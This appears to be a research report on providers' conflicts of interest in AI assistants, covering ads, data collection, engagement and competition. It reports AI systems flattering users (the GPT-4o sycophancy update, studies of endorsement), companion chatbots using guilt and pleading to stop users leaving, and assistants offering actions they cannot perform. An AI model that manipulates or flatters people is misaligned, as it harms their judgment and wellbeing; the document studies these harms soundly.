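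Some evidence suggests that general assistants do not yet behave like salespeople. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, Tannenbaum (2026) analysed GPT models' first replies to 279 apparent requests for buying advice, mostly by matching phrases rather than interpreting meaning. Recommendation phrases appeared in 22.6 percent of the replies and qualifications such as "it depends" in 39.1 percent. No reply contained a phrase that pushed the user towards a transaction, such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". More recent answers from GPT-5.4 contained such phrases 9.52 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned buying or booking, and never when it was only a request for a recommendation.

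Tannenbaum concludes that the assistants act more like a buyer's adviser than a merchant's representative, and thinks this is probably good for users. The phrase counts support only the narrower claim that the assistants don't press users to buy. An assistant can still steer a traveller by recommending the expensive flight, even if it never urges her to book it. The 279 replies also date from before ChatGPT carried ads.

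A small experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing whether an assistant serves the buyer's interest. Tannenbaum gave GPT-5 nano five invented shopping problems, once with instructions to act as a truthful general assistant and once as a responsible sales representative. The sales version proposed a concrete next step in all five cases, compared with two for the general assistant, but each version clearly chose the right product in only three. In one case, the sales version told a customer who might outgrow an office after six months to take a 24-month lease, while the general assistant did not settle on an option. In four cases, the sales version also offered to do things it had no means of doing, such as shipping a cable. The general assistant did so in two.

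Five cases are too few to show that either role serves buyers better. Tannenbaum's company is also commercially linked to Javo, an AI sales agent, so it benefits if merchants believe they need something other than ChatGPT. In a field study, the same company reports that Javo turned 21.6 percent more engaged website visitors into customers than a general model with the same tools. If that is right, a provider paid by results could earn considerably more by training its assistant to sell than by keeping it as restrained as it is now.

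### Selling the provider's own service

A provider can also promote its own paid plans. Free users of ChatGPT can turn ads off without paying, but they then get fewer messages and may lose features such as image generation. When they reach the limit, OpenAI may show a banner inviting them to upgrade or turn ads back on, either of which can earn the company money.

OpenAI usually gains far more when a user upgrades than it earns from showing that user ads. At the end of August, ads were earning about $1 billion a year and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so the average was at most about $1 per user per year. A subscription to Plus, the cheapest plan without ads, costs $240 a year. The average understates what ads earned from each person who saw them, because many users paid for another plan or lived where ads had not launched, and a subscriber also costs more to serve. But even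 if ads earned $10 a year from each person who saw them, OpenAI would take in 24 times as much from one who moved to Plus. The stronger temptation may therefore be to make the free service a little too limited, although ads have attracted most of the attention.

A provider can limit free use without being disloyal to its users, since every message costs money and free use can't be unlimited. But the user can't see those costs, so she can't tell whether the banner appears when serving her becomes unprofitable or when she is most likely to pay.

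A subscriber also may not know exactly what she is buying. Anthropic promoted Claude Max, its more expensive subscription, as offering 5 or 20 times more usage. In November 2026, a US judge dismissed some claims in a lawsuit over those advertisements but let key ones proceed, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*. A provider that refuses outside advertising can therefore still face a dispute about how it sells its own service, although the ruling doesn't establish that Anthropic misled anyone.

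Providers can favour their own products in less obvious ways. Since September, OpenAI has reserved the right in its advertising rules to decline ads that conflict with its "business interests, or competitive position". It could therefore refuse an ad for a rival assistant, even if that assistant would suit the user better or cost her less. Newspapers and television channels can turn down competitors' ads too. Free Systems found that coding assistants tend to choose their own maker's tools, which is more troubling than OpenAI's advertising rule because users expect advice, unlike advertising, to cover all the options.

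### Can anyone check the answers?

Anyone with an account can see where an ad appears and whether it has a label, and SE Ranking's count and Lurie and colleagues' audit both match OpenAI's description. Users can't check OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers in the same way. OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that ChatGPT can't see an ad by default unless the user shares it. If so, a particular ad can't directly change the answer above it. But a company with separate systems could still train the model on the kinds of answer that had earned the most. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights raises this possibility in *OpenAI's New Business Model* and doubts that users could then be confident that accuracy came before profit in the answers.

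Qiu and Mei explain why such influence is hard to detect. They define it as a difference between two probabilities:

influence = P(*x* | do(π), *u*, *c*) − P(*x* | do(∅), *u*, *c*)

Here *x* is the promoted product, *u* the user's preferences and *c* the conversation. The first term is the probability that the assistant recommends *x*, or that the user selects it, after the provider makes a commercial change π to the system. The second is the same probability without the change. Outsiders can estimate the first by asking the assistant the same question many times, but only the provider can run the system without π.

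Influence is also harder to detect when it doesn't name a product. Software can recognise advertising text inside an answer fairly reliably. But an assistant might tell a traveller that cheap airlines are often late, which would help every expensive airline without mentioning one. Qiu and Mei call this content framing. They describe two further kinds of influence, redirecting what users do next and gradually changing what they want. They argue that both the industry and researchers have concentrated on product mentions, the most visible kind of influence.

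In SE Ranking's data, the advertiser's name appeared in only 4.44 percent of the answers that carried its ad. To learn whether advertising caused any of those mentions, a researcher would need to know how often answers to the same prompts name the company when no ad appears. This comparison is feasible because the same prompt can produce an ad in one session and none in the next. But even a clear difference wouldn't settle whether the ad caused the mention. OpenAI uses the conversation to choose the ad, so an answer that happens to mention Booking.com might attract a Booking.com ad. The comparison would also miss any bias towards advertisers in general that ChatGPT had learned in training, because that bias would be present in both sessions.

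## Do providers collect more data than the user's task needs?

Even if advertisers have no influence on ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI still profits from what users type, because it uses their conversations to choose the ads. Conflicts over data are the hardest of the three to judge, because the same fact can benefit both the user and the provider, and any harm to the user may come much later. A traveller who pays $560 instead of $300 has lost $260. But if an assistant remembers that she has a bad knee, she may get an aisle seat next time without asking, while the provider can use that fact to train a model, target advertisements or set a price.

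A provider can profit from data without being disloyal to the user. The conflict does harm when the provider collects or reuses information beyond what the user's task needs and beyond what she would accept if she knew about it.

*Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 chatbots by typing "pregnancy test near me" into each and recording what its website transmitted. Genspark sent the phrase to Google Maps to display a map, which helps a user find a test. It also sent the phrase and part of the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a service that reconstructs visits to a website so that the site's owner can study them. This second transfer did not help the user during that visit.

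### Training on conversations

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, analysed 28 privacy policies and help pages from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train their models on consumers' chats by default. (Amazon's written policies didn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot.)

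Anthropic previously trained only on the chats of users who opted in. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the new terms as giving users a choice, which they had to make by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) describes the same change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic trains on users' chats unless they turn this off.

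The table combines King and colleagues' findings with later terms from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

| Service | Training on personal accounts' chats | Can the user refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (November 2026) | On by default, including for Plus and Pro subscribers | Yes, and she keeps her chat history |
| Gemini (July 2026) | On while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Yes, but Gemini can then no longer use her Gmail |
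| Claude (since October 2025) | On unless she turns it off | Yes, and Anthropic then keeps chats for 30 days instead of five years |
| Copilot (May 2025) | On by default | Yes |
| Meta AI (May 2025) | On by default | No clear way to |
| Amazon Nova (May 2025) | Apparently on by default | No stated way to |

Even after a ChatGPT user opts out of training, OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if she clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer in it. When a user rates an answer from Google's assistant, Google can collect the last 24 hours of her chats, including any content from her connected apps.

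ChatGPT can answer users' questions without OpenAI training on their conversations, as it does by default for Business, Enterprise and Edu customers.

It is less clear whether an informed user would agree to let the provider train on her conversations. Real conversations can improve later models, so everyone gains if most people contribute, but one person's chats make almost no difference to the assistant she gets. She might sensibly refuse while hoping that others agree. This is a reason to train by default, but only if the risk to each contributor is small.

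One risk is that other people read the chats. Google warns users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. It disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account but keeps them for up to three years, even if she deletes her copy. King and colleagues cite a news investigation in which contractors reviewing chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifiable information. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

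### Memory and inference

Memory benefits the user more directly, since an assistant that remembers a nut allergy saves her from mentioning it every time. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had stored about 80 regular users, who had requested their records under European data-protection law and donated them. Of the 2,050 memories in the records, only 4 percent followed an explicit request to remember or forget something. About 28 percent contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7 percent contained data in specially protected categories such as health. ChatGPT had stored health information about 35 percent of participants, although OpenAI says it trains the system not to remember such details unless the user asks.

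These figures are approximate. The researchers identified requests by searching for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory", which would miss less direct requests. They used GPT-4o to classify the memories, and it agreed with human annotators only 74 percent of the time on average. Users may also welcome some memories they didn't ask for.

A user may be less happy with how OpenAI reuses what ChatGPT remembers about her. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, when the training setting is on, the company may train on remembered information as well as on chats. It can also use memories to choose ads. To remove a fact completely, the user must delete the saved memory, the chat in which she first mentioned it, and any copies in files or connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the fact up, but OpenAI still has it.

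An assistant can also infer things that the user never said. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks ChatGPT to draft an email requesting sick leave. She hasn't described her health, her job or her relationship with her manager, but a model could plausibly infer all three. A tactful email may depend on such guesses, but storing them afterwards is harder to justify, because Alice can't correct or delete a conclusion she doesn't know about.

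Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (*Big Help or Big Brother?*, 2025) tested ten assistants that work as browser extensions. They exposed each one to clues about a user's location, age, gender, wealth and interests, then questioned it. In the tests based on web searches, four of the ten, including Copilot, picked up all five characteristics and used them to personalise answers.

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) says that the company doesn't process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people. Read literally, this doesn't rule out inferring something sensitive from ordinary data, such as money trouble from repeated questions about cheap meals.

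### Advertising

On ChatGPT's plans with ads, OpenAI always uses the current conversation to choose which ads to show. If the user has personalisation on, it can also use her past chats, ChatGPT's saved memories about her and how she has responded to earlier ads. To keep a conversation out of ad selection, she has to use a Temporary Chat, pay for a plan without ads or accept a lower limit on free messages. OpenAI says advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks, and never the chats.

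Reports differ on whether OpenAI personalises ads by default. Hindustan Times' *Last resort to reality* (2026) concluded in January that it would, because OpenAI had promised that users could turn personalisation off. Pogorelec's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI would ask users to opt in first. The rules may depend on the country, since OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

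The terms have also changed quickly. OpenAI's June 2025 policy ruled out processing personal data for "targeted advertising", as Hindustan Times noted. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) reports that the policy of 30 April 2026 was the first to state explicitly that OpenAI receives purchase data from advertisers and shares some user information with marketing partners. OpenAI could learn that someone who asked ChatGPT about mattresses later bought one. OpenAI doesn't give marketing partners the conversations. WIRED found the marketing settings already switched on for free users, according to *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users*.

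Meta gives users less control. Since 16 December 2025, it has used people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and ads they see across its apps. When Meta (2025) announced the change that October, more than a billion people were using Meta AI every month. According to *Your Meta AI Chats Will Soon Influence the Ads You See* (2025), users can limit ads on particular topics, but the only way to keep their conversations out of ad targeting is not to use Meta AI. Meta says it doesn't target ads using topics such as health, political views and sexual orientation. The topics listed in the article don't include debt or income, which would interest a payday lender.

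Google says that it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads and will tell users if this changes. But if a user adds a product to her Google shopping cart from Gemini, Google saves the purchase data in Google Wallet and, depending on her settings, can use it for advertising. Anthropic shows no ads in Claude and says in *Updates to our Privacy Policy* that it doesn't sell users' data.

### What reaches other companies

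A provider may also let other companies collect data through its website. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) audited 42 chatbots in May 2026, 25 of them general-purpose and 17 specialised in education, health or law. It found that 21 sent outside tracking companies the titles of conversations, which usually summarise what the user asked, and that nine sent the user's exact words. In 15 of the 21 cases, one company received both the conversation and the user's email address, so it might be able to connect them. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the title and email address together to Meta and ByteDance.

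Tracking software routinely reads the title of a web page, and on a chatbot's site the title often describes the conversation. Bekos and colleagues consider the capture of these titles inadvertent, and the audit doesn't show that the providers sold conversations. If the capture was inadvertent, it is a conflict of interest only where a provider knowingly lets it continue. ChatGPT's site sent conversation titles to Meta during the audit, but OpenAI had removed the trackers before the researchers' follow-up tests.

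The audit covered websites, not mobile apps, and the researchers accepted every cookie request, so a more cautious user might expose less data. Jazlan and colleagues found that the private modes some chatbots offer substantially reduced tracking.

In one test of 20 chatbots, 17 shared data with at least one outside company. The exceptions were Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai. For Gemini and Meta AI, this is weak evidence of privacy, because Google and Meta run large advertising businesses and don't need an outside company to collect data for them. Gemini's page titles, for example, went to Google's own analytics service.

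### The travel assistant that asks for a mailbox

Suppose a traveller wants a flight to Chicago. The assistant needs her dates and budget, but it asks for access to her whole mailbox.

| What the assistant can read | What the traveller gains | What the provider could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Flights on the right days | The right time to advertise hotels |
| Budget | No flights she can't afford | The highest price it can recommend |
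| Hotel confirmation | A flight that fits her booking | Knowledge of which rivals she uses |
| Receipts for past flights | Her usual airline and seat | An estimate of what she will pay |
| Payslips and bank letters | Nothing for this trip | An estimate of her wealth |
| Letters from a clinic | Perhaps help with a medical need | Clues about her health |
| Messages from friends | Perhaps a shared travel plan | Information about people who never agreed |

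The hotel confirmation is a reasonable extra, but she could forward that one email. The old receipts would save her a few minutes describing her preferences. Most of her other emails are worth more to the provider than to her.

Collecting only what the task needs would still leave a conflict, because the task needs her budget, and a provider that earns commissions can profit from that too. If she says she can spend $600, the assistant can recommend the $560 flight with little risk that she will reject it. Access to payslips could have a similar effect even if nobody planned it, as happened in *Et Tu, Brute?* with assistants that could read users' emails.

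A provider with permission to search a mailbox doesn't necessarily copy all of it, but providers differ in how they use the messages they read. Mistral AI says in *Do you use my Connectors data for training?* that it never trains on data from connected mail, calendars or files, even on free plans. Google's terms allow it to use information from connected apps to improve its services, including its AI models. Gemini also can't use Gmail unless Keep Activity is on, which lets Google train on the user's chats. A traveller who wants Gemini to find her hotel confirmation must therefore allow that training, though Mistral's policy shows that finding an email doesn't require it.

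Google sets a stricter limit for Google Photos. In its *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*, it promises not to use personal data in Google Photos to train generative models outside that service. But if a user shares a photo from Google Photos with the Gemini app while Keep Activity is on, Google uses that photo to improve its services.

Some assistants have collected far more data than they needed. Vekaria and colleagues found that the browser extension Merlin captured the pages users visited and what they typed into web forms. It collected medical records from a university's health portal and a social security number entered on the US tax authority's website. Other extensions offered similar help while sending only part of a page to their servers.

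### Is it a fair exchange?

Users get something in return for their data. Advertising helps pay for free access to ChatGPT, and according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), further training on people's conversations improves its answers. Someone who can't afford a subscription might happily accept this exchange.

OpenAI trains on conversations by default even for Plus subscribers, who pay, so free access doesn't explain the default. Business customers also pay, but the default excludes their conversations, probably because a company's lawyers read the contract and could insist on such a term, whereas a single subscriber has little bargaining power.

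Few users can know what they are agreeing to. King and colleagues had to consult six documents to work out OpenAI's practices, and they found that nearly every company's main privacy policy left out important details that appeared on secondary pages. Anthropic did ask every user in 2025 whether they agreed, but it preselected an answer, so the number who left the default alone is weaker evidence of what people accept than the share who agreed would have been without a default.

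How much a user loses by refusing also varies. A ChatGPT user can turn off training and keep the same service, but a Gemini user who does so loses the connection to her mailbox. Someone who doesn't want Meta to use her conversations for advertising has to stop using Meta AI, and even that may not be enough, because Facebook also records what other people tell Meta's AI about her, according to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*.

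## When does keeping users engaged work against them?

Every extra conversation gives a provider more data and, on a service with advertising, another place for an ad. Engagement can still be good for users. A traveller who planned one good trip with an assistant will probably use it for the next, and the provider then earns more because it helped her. But usage figures also rise if she comes back because the assistant called her plans brilliant, stays longer because it kept offering one more suggestion, or keeps an account she meant to close because the provider made closing it unpleasant.

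Whether keeping a user engaged works against her depends on what she gets from the extra time. In the earlier example, where the user's benefit peaks at six minutes, the seventh minute adds to engagement but reduces her benefit. Nobody can observe that peak in a real conversation, so researchers look for other signs, such as people continuing to talk after saying they want to stop, or liking an assistant more without finding it more useful.

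### A target or a by-product

A provider can deliberately pursue harmful engagement by setting a target, such as time spent or return visits, and then choosing features or training the model to meet it.

The same result can occur without any such decision. Companies train models partly on people's ratings, so if people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree with users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* treats the training method and the business model as separate sources of the problem, and points out that the training method has this effect however the company earns its money.

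### Why seeming helpful can be worth nothing

Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) show in *Generative AI as Economic Agents* that rewarding an assistant for seeming helpful can go badly wrong, even if the assistant never says anything false. In their example, a user is choosing between two products. Product A is worth 0 to her. Product B is worth 2 if it has both of two features and −1 otherwise. Each feature is present with probability one half, independently of the other. The assistant knows which features B has but can tell her about only one, because in practice no assistant can pass on everything it knows.

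Without advice, she buys A, because the average value of B is

1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × (−1) = −1/4

The assistant's reward is the improvement that its answer appears to bring, which is how much better off she would expect to be if she took the answer at face value. If the assistant reports a missing feature, B is certainly worth −1, so she buys A as she would have done anyway, and the reward is 0. If it reports a feature that is present, the other feature is still a coin toss. B then appears to be worth

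1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × (−1) = 1/2

and the reward is 1/2. The assistant therefore reports a present feature whenever there is one, and a missing feature only when B has neither.

Now suppose the user understands this. When she hears that B has a feature, she learns only that B does not lack both. Three equally likely possibilities remain, and B has both features in only one of them, so its average value is

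1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × (−1) = 0

This is no better than A. The assistant has told her the truth and she has drawn the right conclusion, but she is no better off than if she had never asked. (The result assumes that when B has both features, the assistant picks one at random. If it always mentioned the same one, she could learn something from its choice.)

The problem is the reward, because the same assistant could help her by choosing differently. The table shows the average reward and the average benefit to the user for three ways of choosing.

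| Which feature the assistant reports | Average reward | Average benefit to a user who knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A present one, if there is one | 0.375 | 0 |
| Either one, at random | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A missing one, if there is one | 0.125 | 0.5 |

The reward ranks the three in exactly the wrong order. A provider that compared them by how helpful they seemed would choose the worthless one. A trusting user expects to gain 1/2 by buying B but on average gains nothing. If B with both features were worth 1.8 instead of 2, she would still buy B and lose on average.

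The assistant in the example receives its reward before the user has tried the product. Immorlica and colleagues note that judging satisfaction in hindsight might avoid this problem. However, people usually press the thumbs-up button beside an answer before they know how the advice turned out.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI had noticed a problem, and it changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

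OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on its user forum, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

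This looks like a by-product of training rather than a deliberate goal. OpenAI's account doesn't mention rewarding time spent, and the company withdrew an update within days even though its test users had liked it. Outsiders have only OpenAI's word for which rewards it used. But the account is unflattering, since it describes staff overriding a warning from their own experts because of the approval figures.

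### What flattery does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found milder flattery in all 11 leading models they tested, including GPT-4o. They gave the models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour, and the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. Some of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time. These models are now more than a generation old, so the percentages may not describe the assistants of late 2026.

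Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either took their side or did not. Those with the flattering assistant rated themselves 25 percent more "in the right" and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the assistant more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher.

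Some of these people may have been right about their conflicts, in which case the extra conviction did no harm. But flattery had even larger effects in two experiments with imaginary disputes where outside readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. A more serious limitation is that the other assistant disapproved of the user's conduct instead of staying neutral, so the results may partly reflect a dislike of criticism.

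*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants with an assistant, either flattering or neutral, discussed personal matters with it every other day. By the end, those with the flattering assistant rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The flattering assistant's users spent no less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, but it came from only three weeks of scheduled conversations.

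In a separate test, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant without being told which was which, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. So a provider could fairly claim that a flattering assistant gives most people what they want.

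People's preferences after one short conversation may not predict what they enjoy after twenty. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal workings to make it behave more or less like a friend. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. People did not find the friendlier versions more helpful overall.

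Attachment moved in the opposite direction. People were sadder to end conversations with the friendlier versions, and their sadness increased over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health. They warn that the short-term preferences companies typically use in training overstate how much people will like a friendly model in the long run. As in Immorlica and colleagues' example, training rewards the model too early.

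### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from a chatbot, and some users say goodbye before they close them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. In five of the apps, 37 percent of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, neediness or a similar tactic to keep the user there. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, never used these tactics.

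To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues built their own chatbot and had 1,161 participants talk to it for 15 minutes. Each participant then said goodbye, received one of six replies, and could leave or continue. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
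|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user leaves | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 70 |

A minute or so is a small loss, but this is the clearest evidence of use rising against people's wishes, because they had just said they were leaving. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger led people to answer the more aggressive replies. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. De Freitas and colleagues examined 250 of the conversations that continued and found that about three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to go.

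The table also shows that users' displeasure does little to protect them. The crudest tactics made people want to quit the app, which gives a company reason to avoid those tactics. But the hint kept people longest and did not measurably increase their intention to quit. As with hidden commissions, the most profitable tactic may be the one that users mind least. The experiments didn't test whether people would tire of the hint if they saw it every day.

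The audit doesn't show that the companies planned any of this. Some of these apps let users create the characters, and a model playing a needy lover may produce a needy goodbye without anyone asking for it. The results for Flourish suggest that a company can prevent such replies. Intent is easier to infer when an emotional appeal appears as a user tries to delete an account. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), which analyses users' stories of addiction, includes a complaint about an account-deletion message that invoked "the love that we shared".

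### The cost of useful help

Heavy use can work against users even when the assistant neither flatters them nor discourages them from leaving. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 625 American ChatGPT users were paid to stop using AI assistants between May and July 2026, some for two weeks and the others for one day. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Their working hours and mood did not change significantly. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

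The evidence has weaknesses. Participants knew how long they had to abstain, which could have affected their answers. About 86 percent of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74 percent of the other group, but the estimates were similar after Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this. Everyone had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who relied on it most.

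If the effect is real, it comes from helpfulness rather than disloyalty. A traveller who asks ChatGPT about Chicago instead of calling a friend who lives there gets a faster answer, and she may consider that a fair exchange. But neither she nor the provider is likely to notice that she is calling her friends less.

Other evidence is less worrying. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Severe attachment also seems rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would still be 1.5 million people at a billion weekly users. Estimates of dependence also vary with the definition.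 *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that existing scales did not match young adults' own reports of whether they were dependent.

### Does correcting the behaviour remove the conflict?

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update in less than a week. But a correction can improve a model's answers without removing the conflict of interest, as *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* argues about engagement in general. Users still can't tell which answers the developer's interest in engagement has influenced.

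How far the argument applies depends on what the developer measures. The paper distinguishes three cases. Measures of real benefit to users create no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute for those measures, and relying on them is at first a failure of competence. Engagement measures tied to revenue create a true conflict because they connect decisions about the model to the developer's own income.

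Under the fiduciary rules that the paper draws on, someone with a conflict of interest must eliminate it if possible, otherwise prevent it from affecting their judgment, and stop the activity if they can do neither. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, so a firm can change one without the other. But if a company trains an assistant to increase engagement, the incentive shapes the advice. According to the paper, current methods probably cannot fully separate the two.

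This reasoning is sound for a provider that trains on engagement, but the paper doesn't show that any particular provider does. By OpenAI's account, the GPT-4o update belongs in the second category, where correcting the mistake is the right response. But ChatGPT carried no ads in April 2025, when OpenAI quickly reversed the update. A similar correction today could reduce advertising revenue as well as approval ratings, so that reversal is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do now.

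Providers say they don't optimise for time spent. Even if that is true of how they train their models, engagement can still have a large influence on which versions they release. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the results it examines when it tests a new version on a small group of users. If a company repeatedly releases whichever version people use more, it selects for engagement even if it never rewards engagement in training. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it gives usage that much weight.

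A second reply is that long conversations cost a subscription business money. This is a good reason to expect shorter conversations, but not more candid ones, because flattery costs no more to produce than honesty and the business needs people to renew. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery made people more willing to return, which is worth money to a provider even if each visit is brief. Manipulation can also occur without advertising. Replika sold premium features and carried no ads when De Freitas and colleagues tested it, yet 31 percent of its replies to users saying goodbye used manipulation to keep them from leaving.

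## Do competition and subscriptions keep providers honest?

Flattery can keep subscribers, but so can good service, and users who feel badly served can leave. Optimists argue that the risk of losing users matters more to a provider than any side revenue it could earn by acting against their interests. A traveller who learns that her assistant steered her to the $560 flight can switch to a rival the same evening. The provider then loses her future payments, and possibly those of everyone who hears her story. A subscriber also decides every month whether the service is worth the fee. Sam Altman made a similar argument in 2024, when he said that ads risk misaligning a company's incentives with its users' and that he would rather people paid directly (Forbes India's *OpenAI's ad turn*).

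Providers also compete on trust. The Straits Times' *New world for users and brands as ads hit AI chatbots* describes Anthropic's television ad mocking chatbots that slip sales pitches into advice. It also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called "trust in security and privacy" the most important thing for an assistant.

Users can leave quickly. On 28 February 2026, after OpenAI agreed to work with the US Department of War, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent in a day, as Lee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. That weekend Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store rankings. According to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), ChatGPT's share of daily users among the seven largest chatbot apps fell from almost 52 percent to 38.7 percent in the six months to March, while Claude's rose from under 2 percent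 in December to 10 percent.

### When the threat of leaving is weak

Competition can prevent steering only if users can tell good advice from bad, switching is easy, and rivals don't have the same incentive to steer. Users could learn about OpenAI's military contract from the news, but fewer than a quarter of the readers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment noticed that a chatbot was promoting certain books.

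People may keep using an assistant even after they learn of a problem with it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a label telling people that an assistant was sycophantic reduced their stated likelihood of returning by only 0.15 standard deviations.

A provider that manipulates users may also bear only part of the damage to reputation if its conduct makes people suspicious of all assistants. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes an assistant's manipulative tactics. People who saw the tactics exposed trusted the assistant's intentions much less than those who did not. After the researchers told both groups about the assistant's true incentive, both also trusted AI in general less than before.

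Competition can even reward steering. Suppose two assistants each cost $20 per user a month to run, but the second earns $4 per user a month from hidden commissions, so it can charge $16 and break even. Users who can see the prices but not the commissions will choose the cheaper assistant, and the honest provider must either lose customers or take commissions too. This argument is weaker for visible ads, because users can compare a service that has them with one that doesn't.

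### How ads affect people who never see them

A user who dislikes ads can pay for a plan without them, but ads may raise the price of that plan. Ji and colleagues show how in *Monetizing Intelligence*. They model a single provider with no competitors, which offers a menu of plans that differ in capability, advertising and price. Capability, *q*, includes the usage allowance as well as the quality of the answers. Advertising intensity, α, runs from 0 to 1. Users differ in how much they value capability, θ, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The provider knows this distribution but not any individual's θ, so it must let users choose their own plans. A user's benefit is

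θ × *q* × (1 − δα) − price

Here δ is the share of the assistant's usefulness that is lost at full advertising. Ads might bias a recommendation, make the user trust a good answer less, or lead her to withhold details that the assistant needs. The provider's advertising revenue from her is

*k* × *q* × α + *r* × (α − α²/2)

where *k* measures how much capability adds to the value of ads and *r* is what ads earn regardless of capability. Supplying capability costs *q*²/2, so each improvement costs more than the last.

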